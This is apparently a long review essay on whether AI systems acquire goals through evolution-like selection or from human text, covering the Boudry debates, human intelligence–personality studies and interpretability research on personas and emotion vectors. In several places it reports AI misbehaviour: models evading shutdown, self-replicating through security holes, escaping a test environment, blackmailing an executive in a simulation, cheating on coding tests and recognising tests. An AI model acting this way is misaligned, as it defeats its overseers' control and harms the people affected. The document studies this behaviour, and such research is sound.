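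*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why the comparison with dogs isn't reassuring. Breeders selected dogs for traits that had no effect on people's ability to control them, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive them and escape. The summary adds that any imperfect attempt to control AI systems' reproduction selects most strongly for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

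How far that last claim holds depends on who does the copying. Suppose 1 per cent of a program's copies have a quirk that makes them hard to shut down. In the first case, the program copies itself across the internet while defenders try to delete it. In each round, 10 per cent of the ordinary copies survive, compared with 50 per cent of the quirky ones, so the ratio of quirky to ordinary copies grows fivefold. After three rounds, 56 per cent of the copies have the quirk.

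In the second case, a developer makes all the copies, using only programs that pass a shutdown test. Even if the test catches only half of the programs with the quirk, their ratio to ordinary programs halves each round. After three rounds, only about one copy in 800 has the quirk.

But the quirk might also make a program more capable. If the developer therefore copies quirky programs that pass the test three times as often as ordinary ones, the ratio of quirky to ordinary programs grows by half in each round (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). After ten rounds, 37 per cent of the copies have the quirk, even though the developer is still in charge. Much of the dispute is about whether greater capability does make AI harder to control in this way.

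In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry thinks intelligence doesn't determine what a system wants. He points out that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. The example shows that ability at one task needn't bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it has no opportunity to get around its owners. A system that writes software and uses the internet has that opportunity, and chess programs are little evidence of what it would do with it.

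Müller and his co-authors claim that AI research is already drifting towards an ecosystem. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which programs rewrite their own code and the better versions produce further versions. Boudry has a better answer to this claim, which is that humans chose the coding tests that determine which versions do well, and that nothing in the system reproduces in the wild. He also denies that having many selectors amounts to having none. His example is the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and whose different tastes produced many breeds.

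*Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so testing may miss rare disasters. For example, a fault that appears once in a million tasks has only about a 1 per cent chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, but it would appear about 100 times in 100 million uses. Boudry responds that breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years and also had to judge by results. That's true, but a farmer's mistake usually spread slowly, while a company can give millions of people the same faulty model on the same day. An AI might also work out what its developers are looking for, which no dog ever did with its breeder.

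Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands how people select AIs and hides its selfishness so that they will select it. They reply that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, who claims that selection would produce the selfishness. But an AI could have reason to hide any goal its developers would remove, including an unselfish one it picked up by accident in training. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out such scenarios.

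Müller and colleagues also cite two experiments, one in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and one in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security holes in other computers. They accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. For that to happen, copies would also have to differ in ways their descendants inherited, and keep finding computers to run on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable tests for when a system has become this evolvable. The two sides don't currently agree on how to judge how close any real system is to that point.

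Boudry and his opponents disagree less about what to do. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, though he expects it to get loose at some point. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AIs hunting feral ones. His opponents fear that people could lose that contest, so they want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

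### Evolved goals and programmed goals

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler questions whether anything in AI development could be selfish. He explains that natural selection acts on whole organisms, and one that doesn't keep itself alive long enough to reproduce passes nothing on. Machine learning selects among the numbers inside a network, and developers select among network designs, training methods and datasets. Both processes keep whatever makes the system do its tasks well, and neither rewards it for continuing to exist.

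It may not even be clear what would be trying to survive. A single AI product can use dozens of models that start up for one small job and then stop. A fleet of machines can pool what each of them learns, so the knowledge outlasts each machine. Drexler describes current systems as having "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role.

Drexler accepts that AI can behave like a creature with goals. Language models learn how people pursue power and cling to life from the text in their training data, and can act the same way when the context calls for it. Commercial pressure and training by reward can also produce goal-directed behaviour. He calls this contingent agency because it results from choices that developers could make differently, whereas survival and reproduction have shaped every feature of an animal. He worries more about systems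 that become very good at pleasing people in ways that harm them, as social media already does.

Drexler's account of what training selects for is convincing, but selecting for one trait often produces others. Nobody trained the models in the shutdown experiments to stay on, yet several got around the shutdown. The risks are contingent in the sense that developers could avoid them by making different choices, but developers might not do so if agents that push past obstacles sell better.

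Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees with Drexler and blames much of the confusion on the word "goal". He says evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that persist in every situation and belong to a self they want to preserve, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self. A language model, he notes, will do nothing indefinitely if nobody prompts it. He thinks most stories about AI takeover give machines drives like those of evolved creatures without explaining where the machines would get them.

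Boudry applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else has no idea what it's doing, but its genes spread if the trick works. A language model gains no descendants by misleading someone, so Boudry calls this the appearance of deception, like a chatbot's declaration of love. That may be the right way to use the word in biology, but it's less helpful for predicting what a model will do, because a person who acts on false information comes to the same harm whether or not the model had anything to gain.

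Several readers of Boudry's essay objected that his description fits chatbots better than agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. One wrote that agents do pursue goals, and that the length of time they can do so has been doubling about every seven months. If so, agents with fairly stable identities and long-term goals may arrive soon. Another cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, stealing passwords and moving between online services over a weekend to avoid detection. This reader thought the models needed only great skill at pursuing their immediate task, not malice or ego.

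The objection shows that Boudry's two kinds of goal leave out a lot. He groups persistence, a sense of self and a wish to survive together because they occur together in animals, but engineers can supply them separately. An agent that manages a building project for a year needs to remember its plans and return to them after every interruption, but it doesn't need to care what happens to it when the building is finished. Even the model that sits there until the end of time would start acting if someone set a timer to send it a message every morning.

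A long-running agent may therefore have goals that last for months and affect everything it does, without anything like an animal's fear of death. It could still do a lot of damage while it was working. But people would have to look for the cause in its task and training, and the reasons a human or an animal would have for acting the same way might be a poor guide to when the agent would stop.

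## Whether intelligence predicts values among people and animals

Intelligence varies among people and among animals, so researchers can check whether the more intelligent ones want different things. With people, they usually compare scores on ability tests with answers to personality questionnaires. The questionnaires cover how people treat others and what interests them, which gives some idea of their values, but they don't cover final goals.

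### Personality and intelligence

Stanek and Ones's *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (2023) contains the largest collection of these comparisons. It is part of a project that, according to the University of Minnesota, combined over 1,300 studies of more than 2 million people in 50 countries. The table shows how general mental ability correlates with the "Big Five", the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. Stanek and Ones corrected the figures for measurement error.

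| Trait | Correlation with ability | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (interest in ideas, art and new experiences) | 0.26 | 280,446 |
| Conscientiousness (diligence and order) | 0.01 | 345,165 |
| Agreeableness (kindness and getting along with others) | −0.01 | 329,621 |
| Extraversion | −0.02 | 393,929 |
| Neuroticism (a tendency to negative emotions) | −0.08 | 403,087 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in one score that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.2 therefore accounts for 4 per cent of the variance. If intelligence and openness had this correlation and both followed a bell curve, someone with an IQ of 130 would still have about a one-in-three chance of being less open than average. The more intelligent of two people picked at random would also be the more open one about 56 per cent of the time.

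Stanek and Ones's book *Of Anchors & Sails* follows a convention that treats a correlation of 0.2 as a medium effect with some practical use. A correlation of that size might well help an employer who hires thousands of people, but it is much less useful for judging what one particular person is like. The correlation between intelligence and agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, is practically zero. Correlations are also near zero for most narrower traits that concern the treatment of other people, including cooperation (0.00), lack of aggression (0.00) and not manipulating others (−0.02).

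The apparent exception, a correlation of 0.26 between intelligence and compassion, depends largely on a single study. More than 99 per cent of the people behind that figure took part in Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. When Stanek and Ones excluded it in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), the correlation for compassion fell to −0.01, based on 3,021 people in 16 samples, and the one for industriousness fell from 0.32 to 0.13.

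Project Talent's sample was so large that chance can't explain its result, but the study gave one questionnaire to one age group in one country. More recent evidence supports the results from the smaller samples. In the supplement to *Unpacking the personality–cognitive ability link*, which pools data from 11 countries, compassion has an association of 0.00 with numeracy after controlling for other traits.

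The link with openness is more reliable. In *Personality and Intelligence*, Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.20 between openness and intelligence in a separate analysis of 162,636 people. Among the explanations they discuss, curious people may do better on tests because they put more effort into learning, or intelligent people may come to enjoy intellectual work because they are good at it. In the second explanation, intelligence would change what people want, though this depends on people enjoying what they do well. Some psychologists also regard intelligence as part of openness, and some openness questionnaires ask people how clever they think they are, which builds part of the correlation into the test.

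Even these modest links vary between countries. GESIS's *Revisiting the Links between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, a study of more than 137,000 adults in 26 countries, found that personality accounted for up to 10 per cent of the differences in ability in some countries and only 1 per cent in others. Controlling for education, gender and migration background shrank the links considerably. Single studies can be even more misleading. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (Colom and Shih Ma, 2024) found a correlation of −0.24 between ability and agreeableness among 299 Spanish university students, meaning that students with higher ability tended to be less agreeable.

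### Psychopathic traits

Agreeableness questionnaires mostly measure ordinary differences in niceness, so they could miss a link between intelligence and more extreme traits. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* looked for such a link in the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold, manipulative attitude to other people). It tested two opposite hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people tend to exploit others, and the "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for a disadvantage. The 48 samples supported neither hypothesis.

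*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a larger analysis of 143 studies, also found no meaningful link between intelligence and any of the three traits. Its evidence is much better for psychopathy, with 192 results, than for narcissism and Machiavellianism, with 15 each. Results varied a good deal between studies, mostly for reasons the analysis could not identify. Clearer Thinking found larger effects in its own study and couldn't explain the difference.

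*Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019) reports an overall correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, which accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the variance. But more intelligent people scored slightly higher on the interpersonal part of psychopathy, which includes superficial charm and manipulation, and slightly lower on the emotional part, which includes callousness and lack of remorse.

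The correlation was somewhat stronger, at −0.13, for antisocial personality disorder. But doctors diagnose that disorder largely from behaviour such as repeated lawbreaking, and people may obey the law because they care about others or because they see that crime would probably leave them worse off. To tell these reasons apart, researchers need to change the incentives and see whether people's behaviour changes.

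### Cooperation for money

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports several versions of an experiment at the University of Warwick, with 792 participants in total. In the main version, students took a reasoning test and came back two days later to play a game for money. The researchers had put students with high scores in some sessions and those with low scores in others, without telling them how the groups were chosen.

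The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately chose to cooperate or defect. They earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round, the same pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing again. Otherwise, each player got a new partner.

Both groups cooperated about equally often at first, but over the session cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring group. This difference is far bigger than any in the personality data, and a reader could easily conclude from it that the cleverer students were nicer.

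But when Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual high-scoring session. The payoffs help to explain why. Suppose some players always defect, while others are conditional cooperators, who start by cooperating and defect only after their partner has. A match lasts four rounds on average with a 75 per cent chance of continuing, and two with a 50 per cent chance. The table gives a player's expected points for a whole match.

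| Player and partner | Four rounds on average | Two rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with another one | 192 | 96 |
| Constant defector with a conditional cooperator | 125 | 75 |
| Conditional cooperator with a constant defector | 87 | 37 |
| Constant defector with another one | 100 | 50 |

Against a constant defector, conditional cooperation scores 13 points less than constant defection in both long matches (100 − 87) and short ones (50 − 37). Against another conditional cooperator, it scores 67 points more in long matches but only 21 more in short ones. It is therefore the better strategy in long matches if more than about 16 per cent of partners are conditional cooperators (13/80), but in short matches only if more than about 38 per cent are (13/34). The high-scoring students cooperated a lot in the long matches, where cooperation was more likely to pay off, and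 much less in the short ones.

The low-scoring students were also more likely to make the mistake of defecting after a round in which both players had cooperated. This gained them 2 points at once but tended to lose them more later. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. In another game, where breaking off cooperation brought no immediate gain, both groups cooperated equally well.

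Proto and colleagues also asked some students whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, and the higher- and lower-intelligence groups gave similar answers. When the researchers grouped students by agreeableness instead, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, before anyone could learn from experience, but the gap later shrank. Intelligence mattered more in this game as players learned what worked.

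*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a follow-up by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. In one version of a second game, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome that suited them best. Both results are what one would expect from people who cooperate when they think it will benefit them.

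Some evidence suggests that intelligence may predict values among people. Proto and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Burks and colleagues in which people played a trust game only once. The first player could send money to the second, who could then send some back. More intelligent people sent more as first players. As second players, they returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones. Since returning money earned them nothing, they may have had a stronger wish to reward generosity. They may also have been following a habit that benefits them in ordinary life, where people usually meet again.

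### Foxes, bonobos and chimpanzees

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues began an experiment on farmed foxes in Siberia. They let only the animals least fearful and aggressive towards people breed, and paid no attention to intelligence. This is similar to breeding people for kindness and then testing their intelligence, which researchers can't do.

*Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution* summarises later tests of domesticated animals, including these foxes. The tame foxes were better than ordinary ones at solving problems when a person gave them clues, such as by pointing or looking. They had no advantage when the clues didn't involve a person. Dogs show the same pattern compared with wolves.

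The breeders seem to have greatly changed how foxes behave towards people without making them more intelligent in general. Even the foxes' improvement at using human clues may be due to motivation, since a calm fox can watch a person's hand while a frightened one looks for a way out. But how far the experiment separates motives from intelligence depends on what tameness is. According to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, some researchers define tameness as reduced fear and aggression, but one describes domestication as a general decline in animals' perception of their surroundings. On that view, the breeders may have changed the foxes' perception too.

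*Man's Underground Best Friend* reports that domestic ferrets have dog-like social skills that their wild relatives lack, but *Domestication and breeding objective did not shape the interpretation of physical and social cues in goats* found no such effect of domestication in goats. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* notes that some dolphins and seals also seem to understand human signals after years of close contact with people, so an animal can acquire the skill without being bred for it.

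Chimpanzees and bonobos are very similar genetically, but bonobos are more cautious and more tolerant of each other, while chimpanzees rely more on tools to get food. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, gave both species a wide range of problems. Bonobos did better on those that involved understanding others, and chimpanzees on those that involved tools and physical causes. Neither species did better on both kinds of problem, so a difference in overall intelligence is a poor explanation for bonobos' greater tolerance.

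Some of the differences in skill may reflect what the animals care about. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* notes that wild bonobos almost never use tools to feed, yet some captive bonobos have matched or beaten chimpanzees at it. An observer who judged bonobos' ability with tools by their behaviour in the wild would therefore underestimate it. The paper also mentions research in which bonobos cooperated better than chimpanzees to get food because they tolerated each other more.

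### What human correlations can't reveal

The human evidence counts against the idea that people become reliably kinder as they become more intelligent. It is much weaker evidence about minds in general, partly because human intelligence covers a narrow range, which makes correlations smaller. If the correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy reflected a steady decline in psychopathy as intelligence rises, and that decline continued beyond the human range, the correlation would be about −0.57 in a population whose intelligence varied ten times as much, with everything else unchanged. Nobody knows whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse. Language models vary more widely than people in some abilities, which is one reason to run similar tests on them.

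Correlations also can't detect the effects of something that everyone has in common. Nearly all people have two eyes, so the number of eyes a person has hardly correlates with anything, however much eyes matter. Similarly, if any mind above a certain level of intelligence were bound to care about others, and nearly all people were above that level, studies of people would show almost no correlation between intelligence and caring. But they would show the same result if people cared about others only because evolution gave them all similar social instincts. In that case, a machine without those instincts could be far more intelligent than any person and not care about others at all.

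## What language models take from people besides intelligence

A language model has no evolved social instincts, but it has learned from a vast amount of writing by people who have them. This training is the main reason to doubt that today's AI systems share only intelligence with humans. From that writing, a model might pick up human ways of behaving, human concepts, or something that works like human motives. It could have some of these without the others, just as an impressionist can sound like a politician without sharing the politician's ambitions, and a detective can understand greed without being greedy.

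### From predicting people to playing one

Pretraining rewards a model for working out what the writer of a text is like. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, give the example that a frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one. Suppose that half of a shop's customer messages are angry, and that the word "unacceptable" appears in 40 per cent of the angry messages and 2 per cent of the others. A model that can't tell the moods apart does best by giving the word a 21 per cent probability, which scores about −0.51 on average under the logarithmic rule. A model that works out the mood from the opening lines scores about −0.39, which is better because it is closer to zero. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the network helps it to recognise anger, without anyone specifying that it should.

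The same pressure applies to beliefs, aims and habits of speech, so the model learns many personas, and post-training then favours one of them. Marks and colleagues suggest treating each training example as evidence about what kind of character would produce it. In one experiment they cite, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also began to say that the United States had 38 states, as it did around 1880.

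Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why this could happen. Suppose the model gives a 1 per cent chance that its character is a nineteenth-century writer. Suppose also that such a writer would use the old name for a bird half the time, while a modern writer would use it one time in a thousand. A single old name then raises the chance to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 per cent. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but a model that adopted a character from 1880 would take on many other habits besides using old bird names.

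The context of a training example also affects what a model learns from it. Training a model to slip security flaws into code can make it hostile in unrelated conversations, but this doesn't happen if the user in the training examples asked for flawed code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and for playing a bully in the school play.

A language model could inherit human motives only through text, whereas a machine that copied a human brain, as Bostrom imagined, would inherit them directly. The text includes fiction about machines. Researchers once started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about a secret goal that it must not reveal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The more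 likely source is the many stories in which an AI takes over the world to make paperclips.

### Behaving like people

Some of the resemblance to people is comical. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seem to get worse when it does. Developers had no obvious reason to reward any of this, so imitation of people is the best explanation.

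*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how closely a language model's behaviour resembles people's. The researchers rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 volunteers. They then trained a model called Centaur to predict those choices. Centaur consists of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with its original parameters unchanged, and a small set of added parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Only the added parameters were adjusted in training. The researchers tested Centaur on volunteers whose choices were not in its training data.

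| Model | Average score | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | −0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models for particular tasks | −0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | −0.58 | 56% |

The bottom row is the most informative about what language models take from people. Llama had no special training on these choices, yet it predicted them almost as well as models that psychologists had designed to predict them. But its training data may have included published accounts of some of the experiments. The comparison also puts the psychologists' models at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit such models to each person separately.

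Centaur also predicted people's choices in some modified experiments. In one, a familiar task had a new story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. In another, people chose among three options instead of two. In one set of games, it predicted human strategies with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial player's strategies with only 35 per cent. People in the original study had also been worse at predicting the artificial player.

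Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like them. If a volunteer picks one slot machine 53 times and then switches to another for the remaining 47 turns, a program that always guesses "the same as last time" will be right on 98 of 99 guesses. But if the program played by itself, it would never switch machines.

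They therefore let Centaur play alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In one task, two slot machines paid out 80 and 20 per cent of the time, then swapped odds after 50 turns. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched machines. Plain Llama, which was worse at predicting choices in this task, behaved more like the learner they used for comparison. In a card-sorting task that Centaur had not trained on, it made far more errors than people do.

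These results show that Centaur is a poor substitute for human volunteers, but they're not all equally strong. In the slot-machine task, the comparison was with a simple simulated learner rather than real people. The two groups also disagree about a task in which people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they find. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored about as much as people and earned similar rewards, while Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't respond to the number of turns as people do. The groups used different measures, and each result depends on what counts as behaving like a person.

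Other critics accept Centaur's predictions but dispute what they mean. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that its makers toned down their claim of having unified human cognition when theychose to publish in a journal. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether matching people's choices shows that a model shares the mental processes behind them.

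Even if Centaur predicted human choices perfectly, the question of motives would remain open. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the volunteers what to aim for, such as earning points. The volunteers' choices are therefore much better evidence of how people learn, explore and make mistakes while pursuing an assigned goal than of which goals people would choose for themselves.

### Concepts and brain recordings

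Researchers can also look inside a model by studying its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes each word. When a pattern in these numbers reliably accompanies an idea, such as anger, researchers say that the model represents the idea.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text, because the same reality lies behind all the data. If this is right, models might come to resemble brains even without training on human writing, since brains learn about that reality too. But two systems could represent the world similarly and still have very different goals, just as a wolf and a deer could have similar mental maps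 of a forest and want different things from it.

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024 preprint) compares the Centaur model with brain recordings from 94 people, who each made 300 choices in a scanner that tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The researchers used the model's activations before each choice and after each result to predict activity in each brain region. Centaur's activations predicted this activity better than Llama's did, even though Centaur had not been trained on brain data. An ordinary psychological model did much worse than either.

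A successful prediction of this kind means that the activations contain some of the same information as the brain, not that the two work alike. A barometer can help predict how many commuters will carry umbrellas, even though it has little in common with a commuter.

Emotions are closer to motives, and Sofroniew and colleagues have studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents them. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over the stories about each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting pattern for each emotion an emotion vector. The main dimension along which these vectors vary correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second correlates at 0.66 with ratings of how intense they are.

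The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user says they feel great after taking a painkiller, the "terrified" pattern is much stronger for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, though the rest of the message is the same.

Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the match with human ratings very surprising. They expect that much simpler programs that learn only which words appear in similar contexts might arrange emotions in the same way. So the match shows that Claude has learned how people think about emotions, which anyone would expect of a model trained on human writing.

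### Personas and emotions that affect choices

For predicting goals, it matters more whether these patterns influence what a model does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where the assistant character sits among the other characters that models can play. They had three openly available models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles and recorded the activations. In all three models, the biggest difference between roles was between fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The models' normal assistant character was at the extreme consultant end.

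When the researchers pushed a model's activations away from the assistant end, it became more willing to claim to be someone else, and a harder push often made it talk like a mystic. For one of the three models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, they could also examine the base model, where the main differences between roles were almost identical. Some of that similarity may come from shared text, since the base model was processing answers that the finished model had written. But pushing base models in the assistant direction also made them produce helpful human characters, such as consultants and coaches. Post-training seems to have built the assistant largely out of characters that were already in the base model.

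The model is only loosely tied to the assistant character. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own workings often made it drift away. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. A forecast based on the assistant character might have been right at the start of that conversation and badly wrong by the end.

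Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues found patterns in language models for traits such as "evil", flattery and a tendency to make things up. Strengthening a pattern produced the trait. The same patterns changed when a model acquired the trait, whether through training or through instructions in the conversation. The pattern for "evil" was made up of smaller patterns for things such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, and these smaller patterns also respond to examples of those things in ordinary text.

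Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether emotion vectors affect preferences. They had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and rated each activity the way chess players are rated. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would now choose it 77 per cent of the time. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points.

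Researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the simulated office in which an AI can blackmail an executive. They used an earlier version of the model because the finished one recognised the test too often. In one scenario, the earlier version resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" pattern raised the figure to 72 per cent, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent when the "desperate" pattern was strongly suppressed to about 70 per cent when it was strongly added. The model often cheated while writing in a composed tone that gave no warning.

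These experiments are the best evidence that something learned from human emotional life helps drive a model's choices. We learn more from them about how a model pursues a goal than about which goals it has. Desperate people become more willing to break rules to get whatever they want. Adding "desperate" had a similar effect when the model was pursuing two very different goals, avoiding replacement and passing a coding test.

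### People as evidence about how values form

Alex Turner, who led the mathematical work on power-seeking discussed earlier, and Quintin Pope are more interested in how a learning system comes to have values at all than in whether AI copies human ones. In much early work on AI safety, researchers started from idealised agents such as AIXI and asked, for example, how to make one care about real diamonds instead of its own sensor readings. Turner and Pope point out that some people already care about diamonds, and many care about dogs, so a process that produces such values must exist, even if nobody understands it yet.

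They argue that evolution shaped how people learn, and that these values grew out of each person's learning and experiences rather than being written into the brain directly. Turner expects the first AI with general abilities to acquire values in a way much closer to this than to anything in the mathematics of AIXI. Just as the Wright brothers didn't have to breed birds to build an airplane, AI developers wouldn't have to repeat evolution to use this process.

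A common reply is that people treat each other decently for reasons that may not carry over to AI. For instance, people have roughly similar amounts of power, and they often treat much weaker animals badly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that social norms and institutions constrain people but not, so far, AI systems. Pope answers that people vary enormously in how much they care about each other and about weaker beings, and he disagrees that this makes them a poor source of insight. He adds that the principles of bird flight also work for aircraft that can lift a ton, though no bird can. He thinks that until someone knows in detail how people come to care about others, nobody can rule out the same process working in a much more powerful mind.

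That is a good argument for doing the research, but it rests on our ignorance, and nobody can yet say that the process would work in an AI either. If Byrnes is right about the steering subsystem, children learn to care about people partly because inborn rewards make company, approval and other people's distress matter to them. A language model learns from different rewards. Turner and Pope give a good reason to expect that a learning system can come to care about things in the world, but which things might still depend on its rewards.

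### The predictor and its character

A network can predict a character's motives without having them, so the network that plays the assistant might have other motives, or none. Marks and colleagues describe several views of how a language model's network relates to the assistant character. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature with its own goals, which plays the assistant only as long as that suits it. At the other, the network works like a computer's operating system and has no goals, and any goals belong to the character it runs.

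Training might give the network a simple way to switch between characters. Suppose developers reward a model for well-informed answers, but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model can imitate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could learn to play an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or to switch to Bob whenever they come up. Users would be misled either way, but if the model switches to Bob, neither character is lying, so a thorough study of Alice's honesty would miss the problem.

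When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format that marks a message to an assistant, it treated the request as part of a computer file and filled in the rest of the file. This is some evidence against the worry that the model is an alien creature with plans of its own, since such a creature might have used the opportunity to pursue them.

Another experiment makes the opposite extreme harder to defend. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. The user would ask an easy question about dice if it landed heads, and would ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model had to continue the message as the user, and it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variations, it favoured whichever result led to the task that Claude prefers.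 The base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

A pure predictor would have no reason to expect coins to land the way the assistant likes. Either post-training gave the network preferences that match the assistant's, or the assistant's preferences influenced the network's other predictions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, knowing what the assistant prefers helps predict what the model will write, even when it is writing someone else's lines.

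Anthropic compares the model to an actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. Unlike an actor on stage, though, a model can do real harm while playing a character. If it plays a blackmailer while connected to real email, someone receives a real threat. Any motives the model has apart from the character's would matter for predicting its behavior mainly if they could make it abandon the character. Current models show little sign of such motives, but experiments so far don't rule them out.

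### Human concepts without human goals

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that Claude has learned the concepts of emotions without having working emotions. When a person is afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their body prepares to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross see no comparable set of changes in Claude. They also note that the same human emotion produces different brain activity across people and occasions, so a single stable pattern for fear in Claude looks to them more like the meaning of a word than an emotion.

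Sofroniew and colleagues' results support part of this. The emotion vectors respond similarly to the feelings of the user, the assistant or someone in a story, and mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a pattern that tracked a speaker's mood throughout a conversation, and found none that held up on ordinary text. By contrast, a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

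Goldenberg and Gross are less convincing when they say nothing in the model narrows its attention. The network's structure is fixed, but the weight it gives each earlier word changes with the context. Researchers could measure whether adding "desperate" concentrates that weight on the threat, which would be a fairer test than looking only at what the model writes.

We can't predict what a model will pursue just from knowing that it has a large stock of human concepts. Claude has patterns for both "spiteful" and "loving", and a model needs to understand both to predict novels well. The concepts it shares with people describe the range of characters it could play. To predict its goals, we also need to know which of them it will play and how consistently. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found considerable inconsistency in the preferences of even the most capable models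 they tested.

### How far training can move a model

Post-training could also make a model less like the people it learned from. The best evidence comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. The base model had much the same preferences among the 64 activities as the finished one. The main exception was harmful and unsafe tasks, which the finished model liked less. Most of the assistant's preferences therefore seem to come from pretraining, while post-training changed the ones its developers cared about most.

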